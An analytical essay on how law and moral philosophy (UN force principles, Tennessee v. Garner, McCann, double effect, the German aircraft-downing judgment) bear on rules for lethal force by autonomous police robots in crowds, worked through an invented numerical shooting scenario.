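# Absolute Prohibitions and the Weighing of Lives: Rules on Lethal Force for Autonomous Police Robots in Crowds

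## Police robots, lethal force and two kinds of moral rule

*Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) defines a police robot as a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the world in the course of police work. This definition covers both a drone that an officer flies by hand and a wheeled machine that patrols a car park alone. Nearly all police robots watch, search or carry things. An autonomous police robot, in the sense that matters for rules on killing, would select a person and apply force to them without an operator deciding at that moment.

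Anyone who let such a robot use lethal force, meaning force intended or likely to kill, would have to give it rules in advance. Unlike an officer, who can reconsider at the scene, the robot relies on what its makers wrote or trained into it. Moral philosophy suggests two kinds of rule. An absolute prohibition is a rule that no expected benefit can override, such as a ban on ever aiming at someone who poses no threat. A weighing rule requires whichever action has the lowest expected harm. In most police work the two would require the same action, but they conflict when someone threatens life in a crowd.

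### What police robots do today

Police send many robots into places where officers would rather not go. The police in Łódź, Poland, have just acquired a four-legged robot, which an operator steers into dangerous areas to look for hazards before officers follow. It relays pictures and spoken commands and has a purely supporting role, according to Enikos' *Πολωνία* (2026), a Greek news report. In June 2026, deputies in Sacramento County, California, faced a wanted man who had barricaded himself in a garage with a large knife and would not answer them. The deputies, who feared an ambush, taped a magnet to a drone, and one of them flew it to within inches of the man and pulled the knife out of his hand. Once the knife was gone, they could see that he was in an altered state of consciousness, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026).

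Surveillance is the other large use. *Drones and Robots*, an overview by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, lists video and thermal cameras, number-plate readers and devices that register nearby phones. Many American departments also send drones to emergency calls ahead of officers. Chula Vista, California, began doing so in 2018, and by 2023 its drones had gone to more than 16,000 calls, according to Isaacs and colleagues. Such programmes need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. The agency granted 976 waivers between 2018 and April 2025, and an even larger number between then and February 2026, according to *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*.

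Some machines already move without a driver. Knightscope, an American company, sells a robot that patrols unsupervised, and in 2023 the New York police announced one for Times Square and its subway station. *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (2026) reports that police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are considering driverless patrol cars that would follow preset routes downtown and stream video to the department.

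Armed police robots remain rare, but interest in them is growing. Police in Dallas killed a gunman in 2016 with explosives on a remote-controlled robot, and police outside the United States have fitted robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. These three are less-lethal force, which is meant to stop a person without killing but can still kill. In June 2026 the New Orleans police had a draft drone manual on their website that allowed weapons with the superintendent's written approval. The version they adopted on 1 July forbids weapons, and the department told reporters that it would not arm its drones, according to 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*. EFF reported that a private company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools for autumn 2026 with drones that distract an attacker, crash into him or spray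 him with an irritant.

### Who decides to use force

A robot can steer itself without deciding whom to hurt. *Policing Police Robots* (Joh 2016) describes the Chinese AnBot, which patrols independently but uses its mechanical arm and electric riot-control device only when a remote operator commands it. Isaacs and colleagues similarly point out that one machine may need a human to operate it for some tasks, do others while a person monitors it, and do still others unsupervised. For rules on killing, the relevant task is the use of force, for which police could choose among three arrangements.

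When a police robot is under remote control, a human operator decides every use of force. The robot may help by steadying itself or steering around an obstacle, but it does not choose or propose targets.

The middle arrangement, in which robot and person share the work, has two versions. With human authorisation, the robot may pick out a person and recommend force, but it may not use force until somebody approves. With human supervision, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The two differ a great deal in an emergency, because if the person does not respond, the robot must hold its fire under authorisation but can go ahead under supervision. If a supervisor has only one second to object, the robot is, for practical purposes, autonomous. Joh saw this difficulty in military machines, where decisions may take fractions of a second and one person may oversee dozens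 of robots. She also noted that a person who cannot tell how the software reached its conclusion may be in no position to judge it.

Full autonomy removes the person from the decision to use force. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets from sensor data, so that once someone switches the system on, software determines where, when and against what to use force. Armed forces have debated such weapons for longer than police have, but have not agreed on how much human involvement is enough. The US military's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a 2018 government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

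As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a case of a police force letting a machine decide to kill. The Dallas robot could not make its own decisions. The largest current campaign of killing by drone in which police take part, in Haiti, also depends on human pilots. Since March 2025, foreign contractors working for the government, alongside some Haitian police, have attacked gangs with explosive drones. Each pilot wears a closed headset and sees what the drone sees until it explodes, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). Human Rights Watch wrote in 2025 of police use of autonomous weapons as something to expect. At the end of November 2026, Guariglia, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026), was still urging American lawmakers to act before police bring in armed drones and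 robots. There could still be a secret case, since police departments do not always volunteer what they are trying out. In New Orleans, for example, an activist group drew the council's attention to the draft manual.

### Two kinds of moral rule

Deontological ethics judges acts by duties and prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would bring better results. Suppose officers are holding a kidnapper who will not say where he has hidden a child. A deontological rule against torture forbids them to hurt him, even if they feel sure that pain would make him talk and save the child. They may still try many other ways to save the child.

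Consequentialist ethics judges acts or rules only by their results. Utilitarianism, the best-known form, adds up everyone's welfare and counts each person equally. Suppose a driver in a stolen car speeds off through a busy town. A consequentialist commander compares the deaths and injuries a chase would probably cause with the harm the driver would probably do if he got away, and calls off the chase if its expected harm is greater. The driver's guilt matters only to the extent that letting him go would encourage others.

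A rule's wording does not always reveal whether it came from consequentialist or deontological reasoning. A consequentialist may favour a flat ban on chases for minor offences, believing that commanders who decide case by case make too many bad guesses, and a deontologist may count lives when choosing between two permissible acts. The two traditions differ in the occasional case where everyone agrees that breaking the rule would save lives. The consequentialist then has at least a reason to rewrite the rule, while the deontologist may see none.

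Police law already sets three tests for force, which contain parts of both traditions. Necessity requires that no less harmful means would stop the threat. Proportionality requires that the harm done is not excessive for the harm prevented. Imminence requires that the threat is about to become real, leaving no time to wait for a better option. The United Nations' 1990 principles on police firearms, which Human Rights Watch quotes, use the phrase "imminent threat of death or serious injury". Necessity and proportionality both compare harms, much as a weighing rule does, but they serve as limits on when an officer may use force. A robot following a weighing rule would have to take whichever action was least harmful.

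### Why a crowd is the hard case

The two kinds of rule conflict little when an armed attacker is alone in an empty field. They conflict more in a crowd, partly because bystanders, people who pose no threat, stand behind the attacker and on every side of him. A bullet that misses the attacker or passes through him may hit one of them. Bystanders also move, so a child may run into a line of fire that was clear when the robot chose to shoot.

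It can also be hard to tell who the attacker is. A person holding a gun may be the attacker, an off-duty officer, or somebody who has just wrestled the gun away, and what looks like a gun may be a phone. The Sacramento deputies had a drone inches from one motionless man in a garage and were still unsure whether he was waiting to attack them.

The robot's arrival can increase the danger. EFF warned that an attacker may shoot at one of the school drones, putting people fleeing behind it in the line of fire. EFF could not tell from the demonstrations, which mostly showed drones hitting stationary mannequins, whether the drones can detect what is behind them.

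Haiti offers some evidence of what happens when drones use force in crowded places. Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) reproduces Human Rights Watch figures showing that 141 operations killed at least 1,243 people between March 2025 and January 2026, including at least 43 adults who were reportedly not gang members and 17 children. Those two groups made up about one in twenty of the dead, and each operation killed about nine people on average. Il Post reports that a similar drone in Ukraine usually kills one person, but drones there often fly over deserted ground, while in Haiti they often fly over packed neighbourhoods. In one attack in September 2025, drones aimed at a party that gang members were attending killed four children playing in a street nearby.

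These numbers need careful reading because an explosive, unlike a single bullet, harms everyone near it, and because the share of bystanders depends on somebody's judgement about which of the dead belonged to a gang. The pilots were human, so the figures also don't measure how well a machine would choose. They do show how easily a strike on one person can harm the people around him. According to research quoted in Small Wars Journal, some gang leaders have surrounded themselves with civilians to deter the drones, so the number of bystanders near a target can depend on what people believe the rule is.

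The density of a crowd makes holding fire dangerous as well as shooting, because an attacker with hundreds of people within range can kill many of them before an officer reaches him.

### The square example

One standing case makes it possible to compare rules without changing the facts each time. A man in a square of 500 people appears to be shooting. An armed autonomous police robot has him in view and must fire or hold fire. The facts are these:

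- The robot is 95% sure that he is the attacker. If he is not, there is no attack.
- If he is the attacker and nobody stops him, three more people will die.
- A shot from the robot has an 80% chance of killing him.
- Firing causes 0.1 expected bystander deaths.

All the numbers are invented for this example and describe no real robot, weapon or shooting. "Expected" means a statistical average, so if robots fired in ten squares like this one, about one bystander would die in total. The risk to bystanders is the same whether or not the man is the attacker. To keep the sums simple, a shot stops him only if it kills him.

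The example simplifies reality. No robot would know that the attacker was going to kill exactly three more people. The example also assumes that if the robot has the wrong man, there is no attack, as when a firework goes off and a man is holding something dark. This leaves out the possibility that he is a bystander shooting back and the real attacker is somewhere else in the square. Nor does the example include a stun device that might work or an officer who might be close enough to help, although both would matter in a test of necessity.

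If the robot fires, it could kill an attacker, an innocent person it targeted by mistake, or a bystander it wasn't aiming at. If it holds fire, it could let an attacker kill people. The numbers give the odds of each outcome, but whether the deaths should count equally is a moral question, which the two traditions answer differently.

### What the rule-writer has to decide

Whoever writes the robot's rule must first decide how grave and how close a threat must be before the robot may use lethal force, and how certain the threat must be, such as whether 95% is enough. The writer must then say what the robot may never do, and whether a ban on killing bystanders covers only aiming at them or also firing when a stray bullet might hit one. If the rule weighs lives, the writer must decide whose deaths count, and whether an attacker's death counts as much as a victim's. If the rule combines prohibitions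 with weighing, the writer must decide which gives way, and when. One option is a threshold rule, a prohibition that gives way once the harm it would allow exceeds a set amount.

A careful writer could do all of that at a desk, if given the numbers for the square. Whether a robot could work out those numbers by itself, from a noisy and frightened crowd, is a separate question. Even if it could, somebody must decide whether a machine may make this judgement at all. The last decision belongs to a legislature or a police authority, which has to choose one public rule for every department under it: ban armed robots, require human authorisation for each use of force, or allow autonomy.

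## Deciding how grave a threat must be

Neither a deontologist nor a consequentialist would want the robot to shoot a pickpocket, even if its aim were perfect and the street were empty. Both need a minimum level of threat below which killing is not an option, and lawyers have spent decades working one out for human officers.

### What the law asks of human officers

The usual starting point is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). They are not a treaty, but Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, described them as a widely accepted statement of the law (*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, 2014).

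Under Principle 9, officers may fire at someone in self-defence, or in defence of others, against an "imminent threat of death or serious injury". They may also fire in a few related situations, such as arresting a person who presents that danger and resists. In every case, milder means must be insufficient. Officers may shoot with intent to kill only under a stricter condition, when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Heyns took "imminent" to mean a matter of seconds rather than hours.

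The stricter level applies to the square example because the robot can stop the man only by killing him, so its makers could not claim that they hoped only to wound him. An officer who fires to stop a violent rape, Heyns's example for the lower level, may hope that the attacker survives. The robot's makers could still meet the stricter condition, since three lives are at stake and the example offers no other way to save them.

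Under Principle 14, police facing a violent crowd may use firearms only where Principle 9 would allow it anyway, so a riot does not lower the threshold. Police may not shoot someone for smashing shop windows, whether he is alone or among rioters, but they may be allowed to shoot someone who is about to throw a petrol bomb into an occupied flat.

In 2020 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, went further in its General Comment No. 37 on peaceful assembly. It called firearms inappropriate for policing assemblies and ruled out using them simply to disperse people. Police may shoot only at particular individuals, and only when strictly necessary to confront an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The Committee applied the same threshold to rubber-coated metal bullets and banned automatic fire at assemblies.

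The UN Human Rights Committee wrote in General Comment No. 37 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons that can kill participants in an assembly without meaningful human intervention. A legislature that followed this advice would keep the armed robot away from demonstrations, however grave a threat it required for lethal force elsewhere. But the comment interprets the right of peaceful assembly, so it does not clearly cover 500 people who are shopping or waiting for a bus.

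### Flight and past crimes

The American constitutional rule on how grave a threat must be comes from a burglary case. In October 1974 a Memphis police officer, Elton Hymon, saw Edward Garner, who was 15, running from a house where a neighbour had reported a break-in. Hymon was reasonably sure that Garner had no weapon. When Garner began to climb a fence, Hymon shot him in the back of the head and killed him. A Tennessee statute let officers use "all the necessary means" to arrest a fleeing suspect.

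In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state statute could not justify the police shooting of a fleeing burglary suspect. Police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if they cannot otherwise prevent the escape and have probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds, to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. Neither flight nor suspected burglary is enough by itself to establish such a threat.

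The majority reached its decision by weighing Garner's interest in his life against the state's interest in catching suspects. Killing a suspect defeats the purpose of arresting him, since it rules out a trial. The judges saw no good evidence that the threat of deadly force made suspects surrender, and they noted that most American police departments had already forbidden such shootings. They also cited figures showing that only 3.8% of burglaries between 1973 and 1982 involved violent crime. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, replied that burglars had committed 2.8 million violent crimes in those years. The percentage is the better guide to the danger posed by a single suspect like Garner, though her total is a good reason for a legislature to take burglary seriously.

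*Garner* also allows police to use deadly force to stop the escape of someone who has probably committed a crime involving serious physical harm, even if he poses no present danger, after a warning if there is time for one. If the gunman in the square dropped his weapon and ran, a robot following this part of *Garner* might still shoot him. Principle 9 would forbid killing him intentionally unless his escape itself endangered someone's life. The Court's later cases, such as *Graham v. Connor* and *Barnes v. Felix*, deal mainly with how judges should assess an officer's view of events.

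### Planning so that nobody has to shoot

A shooting can look justified at the moment of firing and still be unlawful because of what the authorities did beforehand. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar killed three members of the IRA, the Irish republican armed group, because they believed the three were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. None of them had a weapon or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb. But they had been planning an attack, and their explosives later turned up in Spain.

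The European Court of Human Rights decided the case, *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, in 1995. It asked whether the force had been "absolutely necessary" and strictly proportionate to the aim of protecting people. It examined the planning as well as the shooting. The judges accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to fire. They nevertheless found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life.

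The majority criticised the authorities for letting the suspects cross the border and for presenting guesses to the soldiers as certainties. A soldier who glanced over the parked car had concluded, in effect, that he could not rule out a bomb, but the soldiers who fired were told that there was one. They had also been trained to keep shooting until the target was dead. The nine dissenting judges accused the majority of judging with hindsight, and argued that turning the suspects back at the border would have left them free to try again.

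*McCann* is especially relevant to autonomous robots because much of the decision to kill is made in advance. The engineers who set a robot's thresholds and the commander who sends it out play roughly the same role as the officials who briefed the soldiers. If a microphone picks up a possible gunshot and the software records it as a certain one, the robot may kill, as the soldiers did, because a suspicion was passed on as fact. A government might also have to explain why it sent a robot with a gun but no loudspeaker or stun device.

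### Why only life can justify killing

Heyns summed up the international standard as the "protect life" principle, under which the state may intentionally take a life only to save another. Police may not kill to disperse a protest, protect property or catch a thief who endangers nobody, even if the thief would otherwise escape.

The European Convention on Human Rights is more loosely worded. Enemark (2021) points out in *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing* that it lists making an arrest and quelling a riot among the purposes for which force may cause death. The judges in *McCann* explained that the list mainly describes when police may use force that might kill somebody unintentionally, rather than when they may kill deliberately.

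A common deontological defence of the principle begins with each person's right not to be killed. People who threaten someone else's life can lose the protection of that right for as long as the danger lasts. The gunman in the square could regain it by putting down his gun. Garner had stolen ten dollars and a purse from a house, but he had not threatened anyone's life, so he kept that protection. On this view, shooting him would have been wrong even if it had frightened a hundred other burglars into giving up.

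The 5% chance that the man in the square is innocent is a harder problem for this argument, because an innocent man has forfeited no rights. Some deontologists think a reasonable mistake can justify shooting him, while others think it only excuses the person who fired. The robot's makers would need a justification rather than an excuse, because they decide months beforehand how much doubt to accept and cannot plead panic.

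A consequentialist can defend the same principle. Death is irreversible and worse than almost any loss of property, whereas police may catch an escaped thief later. Officers also make mistakes, and allowing them to kill to keep order would give them many more chances to make fatal ones. This defence depends on the facts. If shooting looters reliably ended riots early and saved more lives than it took, a consequentialist would have a reason to relax the rule.

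The two traditions also explain imminence differently. Consequentialists treat it mostly as a sign that police have no alternative left, whereas police who learn of a murder planned for next month can arrest the planner. Many deontologists add that someone who is only planning a murder has not yet made himself liable to be killed, since he may still change his mind.

The principle sets only a minimum. It does not settle whose life the robot may take, since killing a bystander to save three other people would also be killing to protect life.

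### A machine with no life to defend

Human officers often justify shootings by the danger to themselves. A robot cannot do this, because its destruction is a loss of property and the protect-life principle rules out killing for property. If a man in an empty car park fires at the robot, it may retreat, call for help or let him go on firing, but it may not kill him to protect itself. If he turns towards a passer-by, the robot would be defending someone else.

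Removing self-defence as a reason to shoot should prevent some mistakes. Enemark notes that officers have shot people who moved suddenly but were only reaching for a phone, and then cited fear for their own safety. A drone's remote pilot has no such fear and can take longer to look. Better protection for human officers seems to have a similar effect. Enemark reports that the use of force in Northern Ireland fell drastically after police received full-length shields and fireproof overalls.

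The robot should also warn in more cases than an officer. Principle 10 requires officers to identify themselves and give a warning before firing, unless doing so would put them at undue risk. That exception does not apply to a robot, though the robot may still fire without warning if the delay would endanger other people.

After the Dallas killing, Welinder argued in *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force* that robots could make some threats less immediate and so reduce the need for deadly force. She gave the example of a man with a gun who barricaded himself in an Albuquerque motel room in 2014. Police sent in a robot that released a chemical irritant, and he surrendered. This is a single case, and a favourable one, because the man was shut in a room and the police could wait. Welinder also warned that using robots too widely would dehumanise policing.

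Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, argues that the advantages claimed for autonomous weapons in war are reasons not to let them kill. For the sake of argument, Wood accepts advocates' expectations that these weapons will process information faster than soldiers, aim better and stay free of anger. A robot can also move closer to make sure of a target, because nobody dies if it is destroyed. But the principle of necessity forbids killing an enemy when disabling him would work as well. A machine this capable could usually disable him, for instance by shooting him in the knee, so improving its abilities weakens the case for making it lethal.

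If an advocate replies that real robots are not that good, Wood answers that this abandons the premises of the case for lethal robots. That answer works against anyone who promises near-perfect machines, but less well against someone who claims only that a robot would make somewhat fewer fatal mistakes than a frightened officer. Wood also accepts that killing may sometimes be necessary, and suggests that the robot then ask a human. Anyone who wants the robot to decide alone must show why a human could not make the decision.

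### When waiting costs lives

Wood's argument is strongest when the target is isolated. The knifeman in the Sacramento garage threatened nobody so long as the deputies stayed outside, and a robot could have waited there all day. The gunman in the square endangers the crowd whether or not the robot needs to protect itself.

Suppose also that the man, if he is the attacker, kills one person every ten seconds until three have died. If the robot spends the first ten seconds moving closer, an average of 0.76 people die in that time whom an immediate shot would have saved. This figure is one victim multiplied by the 95% chance that the man is the attacker and the 80% chance that an immediate shot would have stopped him.

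At best, the delay removes all doubt about whether the suspect is the gunman and all danger to bystanders. Removing the doubt saves 0.04 lives, the 5% chance that he is innocent multiplied by the 80% chance that the shot would have killed him. Sparing the bystanders saves another 0.1. If the closer shot also could not miss, it would save a further 0.38 lives among the two remaining victims. The total gain is 0.52 lives, still less than the 0.76 lost. This comparison assumes that killing an innocent man is no worse than failing to save one, which a deontologist may well reject. It also assumes that the gunman kills at a steady rate, but if he stops to reload, a ten-second delay may cause no additional deaths.

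Shooting to wound also has problems in a crowd. Legs are a smaller target than a torso, and a bullet that misses may hit someone else. A man with a shattered knee can keep firing a pistol from the ground, even if, as Wood says, the injury may put him out of a war. Leg wounds can also kill. The Human Rights Committee cited a general power to "shoot for the legs" as an example of the largely unrestricted powers that national law must not grant.

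The robot could try to draw fire by placing itself between the gunman and the crowd. This may help if the robot is large and armoured. A small drone would give little cover and, as EFF warned, could draw fire towards the people behind it.

Enemark suggests that using an armed drone to stop a lone sniper firing on a crowd from a tall building would probably be necessary and proportionate, since nobody else is near him. For a hostage-taker surrounded by hostages or a suspected suicide bomber in a crowd, Enemark prefers an officer on the spot, who can negotiate, watch the suspect closely and accept a surrender. A drone cannot hold someone's arm or put on handcuffs, so its mildest options are sprays, stun devices and projectiles. Firing from overhead would reduce the risk of a bullet passing through the suspect into someone else, but the bullet might ricochet off hard ground.

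Enemark was discussing drones with human pilots. An autonomous robot has the same physical limits as those drones, and it has no pilot to notice that a man with his hands half raised is trying to surrender.

### Drafting the clause

A clause that follows the stricter level of Principle 9, and applies it to a machine, might read:

The robot may use lethal force against a person only if that person is killing others, or will begin to within seconds, and nothing less harmful would stop the killing in time. Flight, disobedience, disorder, and damage to property or the robot are not in themselves threats to life. Whoever deploys the robot must equip it to give warnings and use less-lethal force, and must ensure that its software treats uncertain reports as uncertain.

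The first paragraph does not cover an attacker who is about to maim someone without killing them, for example by throwing acid. An officer could fire at him under the lower level of Principle 9, but could not set out to kill him. The robot would have to rely on its less-lethal weapons, and some victims might suffer terrible injuries as a result. A legislature that finds this too strict could extend the paragraph to injuries likely to cause death or permanent disability, though that would go beyond the protect-life principle.

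The words "in themselves" in the second paragraph keep threats to life within the rule. Setting fire to an empty shop is damage to property, but if people are inside, the fire may kill them. The clause does not specify how sure the robot must be. *Garner* requires probable cause and *McCann* an honest belief held for good reasons, but neither court expressed its test as a percentage.

National laws show how such clauses go wrong. Heyns examined the legislation of 146 countries and found many with phrases like "all reasonable means necessary", which leave almost everything to the officer's judgment. One law let police use weapons where "public order or security" was at stake. Another allowed lethal weapons to stop demonstrators from crossing a police barrier. Some laws required necessity but not proportionality, so police could shoot a fleeing thief if they had no other way to catch him. Others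 based the threshold on the sentence for the suspected crime, often ten years or more in prison, which Heyns considered an unreliable guide to whether a person was dangerous.

Enemark's *A model Armed Drone Code of Ethics* allows a lethal weapon in law enforcement only against a "serious threat", and only if non-violent and non-lethal measures have failed or would fail. The term "serious threat" is too loose, because a police chief could apply it to looting. A better safeguard is the code's requirement that a drone's operator be able to assess the danger as well as an armed officer on the scene. The equivalent for an autonomous robot would be a test comparing its software's assessments with those of such officers.

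"Imminent" can also be read broadly. Enemark's *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones* contrasts helping people who are under attack with killing individuals far from any fighting, and urges armed forces to reject broad readings of the word. Police could read it just as broadly in a riot, where there is always a chance that someone will eventually die. The draft clause therefore refers to a particular person and a period of seconds.

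A robot makes this harder because engineers must define "threat" as something its sensors can detect. If developers train the software on riot footage and label everyone in it as dangerous, it may learn to treat running or a covered face as a sign of attack. The Human Rights Committee warned against treating disguises as proof of violent intent. Justice O'Connor complained that *Garner* gave police no guidance on which objects, from guns and knives to baseball bats and rope, would justify deadly force. A robot that looked only for weapons on a fixed list could ignore a driver steering a van into the crowd, and might shoot a man carrying a baseball bat home from a game.

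## Writing absolute prohibitions

The clause drafted above sets how grave a threat must be before the robot may shoot the person who poses it. It does not settle what the robot may do to everyone else in the square. Deontologists would protect those people with an absolute prohibition. There are four main candidates, and each forbids less than the one before it, at least as its defenders read it:

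- A machine never kills anyone.
- It never kills an innocent person.
- It never intends an innocent person's death.
- It never uses one person's death as a means of saving others.

Under a rule that machines may never kill, the robot holds fire in the square, however sure it is of its target. On average, 2.28 people die whom a shot would have saved, or 0.76 for each of the three victims. Inspectors could easily check compliance by confirming that the robot carries no lethal weapon. But stun devices sometimes kill, and a heavy robot can crush someone, so the rule would have to ban lethal force rather than every death.

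A ban on killing innocent people is harder to apply, because nobody can know before the shot whether it will break the rule. As in the earlier calculation, there is a 4% chance that the man is innocent and the shot kills him. There is also about a 10% chance that a stray bullet kills a bystander, assuming it never kills more than one. Altogether, the shot has roughly a 14% chance of killing an innocent person.

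The drafter must also define "innocent". Suppose the gunman is psychotic and thinks he is fighting off demons. He may be blameless, but he is killing people. A robot cannot assess blame, so it is safer to define an innocent person as someone who poses no threat to anyone's life. Under that definition, the robot may shoot him.

A ban on intending an innocent person's death would stop the robot from aiming at bystanders but not from taking a shot that might hit one. It also does not address the 5% chance that the target himself is innocent.

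A ban on using one person's death to save others would stop the robot from shooting the gunman's brother to frighten the gunman into surrender. Taken literally, it would also forbid shooting the gunman in the square example, where only his death saves the crowd. The ban's defenders reply that stopping someone differs from making use of him. If the gunman had stayed at home, nobody would need to kill him, whereas a robot that shoots the brother exploits the brother's presence. The ban does not cover killing for other purposes, such as punishment, but the threshold clause already forbids that.

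### Double effect

The distinction between intending a death and merely foreseeing it comes from the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. On the usual formulation, an act with both a good and a bad effect is permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the person aims only at the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is great enough to justify the bad.

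Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, discusses the standard example of a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender, expecting that shortening the war will save more lives than he takes. The doctrine of double effect prohibits this because his plan works by killing civilians. It can permit another pilot to bomb a military target even though he expects some civilians nearby to die.

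A robot's makers could turn this into a test of whether its planned shot would still achieve its purpose if every bystander survived. In the square it would, so the 0.1 expected bystander deaths are a side effect. Most defenders of the doctrine would accept that risk to save more than two people.

The test is less convincing if the gunman is holding a hostage against his chest and the robot can hit him only by shooting through her. Strictly, the plan requires the bullet to pass through her body but does not require her to die. Few people would accept that as an excuse for shooting her. Philosophers disagree about how closely a harm must be tied to what someone intends before the harm also counts as intended. A drafter can avoid the dispute by forbidding the robot to direct force at a bystander's body, whether or not the plan requires the bystander's death.

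Judith Jarvis Thomson and other critics doubt that intentions affect whether an act is permissible. If two pilots would drop the same bombs on the same factory, it seems odd to stop only the one who is secretly glad that civilians will die. This objection matters less for a robot's rules, because the drafter can exclude plans that depend on a bystander's death without asking what anyone feels about it.

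### Killing and letting die

All four prohibitions restrict what the robot does, and none requires it to prevent deaths. If the robot holds fire and the gunman shoots three people, he has killed them and the robot has let them die. Absolute rules rely on this distinction because a robot can nearly always avoid killing by doing nothing, but it cannot always save everyone. With two gunmen at opposite ends of the square, for example, the robot might be unable to obey a rule against letting anyone die.

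The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the best-known test case, Philippa Foot's runaway trolley. The trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto another track, where it will kill one. A ban on killing innocent people forbids turning the trolley, but a ban on intending their deaths, or on using them as a means, allows it, because the turn would save the five even if the other track were empty.

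James Rachels argued that killing is not in itself morally worse than letting die. In his example, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same, but finds the child already drowning and watches him die. The second man seems no better than the first. Defenders of the distinction answer that both men are so wicked that any difference between their acts is hard to see. But a police robot, unlike a passer-by, is sent to protect people, so holding fire may be a failure of duty even if it is not a killing.

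If killing an innocent person is so terrible that no benefit can justify it, why forbid one such killing when it would prevent five? Suppose a gunman credibly threatens to kill five hostages unless the robot shoots a bystander. All four prohibitions require the robot's makers to rule out that shot, so five people die instead of one.

Robert Nozick answered in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are "side constraints", or limits on what each of us may do, rather than a goal we should advance even by violating some of them. He argued this because people lead separate lives. The bystander has only one life, and she gains nothing from the hostages' survival that could make up for losing it.

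Thomas Nagel answers in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that anyone who aims at a harm must adjust his actions to bring it about. A robot programmed to kill the bystander would correct its aim if she dodged and fire again if she was only wounded. Nagel thought that pursuing someone's harm in this way is wrong even for a good end, and that failing to prevent another person's crime is not wrong in the same way.

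Both answers are more convincing for an individual than for a legislature, which writes one rule for many robots and may see itself as choosing between more and fewer deaths. But a legislature has its own reason to forbid robots from shooting bystanders on demand, since allowing it would give gunmen a reason to demand it. Huemer also points to a footnote in which Nozick nearly retracts his absolutism. An exception for catastrophes would turn Nozick's side constraints into a threshold rule.

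### The German judgment on hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man circled over Frankfurt's banking district in a small plane and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed without resisting arrest. The German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act with this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, and the act came into force in January 2005.

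Section 14(3) of the Act let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if they had to assume that someone would use it to kill people and if nothing else could avert the danger. They first had to try to warn and divert the plane. Only the defence minister or a deputy could give the order to shoot.

Six people who often flew challenged the provision. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void because the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons for this purpose at home, and because shooting down a plane with innocent people on board would violate their right to life and their human dignity.

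Parliament may limit the right to life by statute, but the right to dignity is inviolable and forbids the state to treat anyone as a mere object. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane are trapped and can do nothing to change what happens to them. If the state shot them down, it would be killing them to rescue others and deciding by itself whether they lived. The judges held that this denies them the value every human being has, so no statute may authorise it.

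The judges then rejected several arguments for the provision:

- **The passengers will die anyway.** Dignity and life have the same protection however long a person has left. Nor can anyone on the ground usually be sure that the passengers are doomed.
- **They accepted the risk by boarding.** The judges called this an "entirely preposterous fiction".
- **They have become part of the weapon.** This treats the victims as things.
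- **Citizens may have to sacrifice themselves for the state.** The judges left open whether any such duty exists, because the statute did not deal with attacks aimed at destroying the state.
- **The state must protect the people on the ground.** It must, and it usually has wide discretion over how. But it may use only constitutional means, and it owes protection to the people on the plane too.

The judges also doubted that a minister would have good enough information. A pilots' association told them that an interceptor can get only so close to a suspicious plane, so a hijacker's aims can usually only be guessed at until the end. A cabin crew organisation added that the situation on board can change within seconds, while messages to the minister pass through several people.

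The judges saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carried only attackers, because holding people responsible for what they have chosen to do respects them as people who make choices. The attackers could save themselves at any moment by turning away. The judges also held them responsible for any remaining doubt about their aims, since they had created the situation. The court struck down this part of the provision only because the federal government lacked the power to enact it.

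The gunman in the square resembles the hijackers, so the court's dignity argument would not protect him. The 5% chance of a mistake is more troubling. A pilot who has strayed off course can show he is harmless by obeying a warning. A man holding something dark when a firework goes off did not create the situation, and he can show he is harmless only if the robot warns him and gives him time to respond.

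The bystanders are most like people on the ground who might be hit by wreckage. Witnesses told the court that forces should not fire when falling debris is certain to harm people in a densely populated area. The judges left this to be decided case by case and did not strike the provision down on that ground. They set no limit on the risk when such deaths are only possible, which is the difficulty in the square.

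Lepsius, in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, welcomed the limits on military power but criticised the court's use of dignity. He argued that the judges decided more than they had to, because they could have stopped once they found that the government lacked the power to enact the provision. Dignity is an all-or-nothing right, so invoking it leaves parliament no room to regulate, and even a constitutional amendment may not infringe it. Lepsius was surprised that the judges spent so little time on the duty to protect people on the ground, since he could not imagine a better case for examining it.

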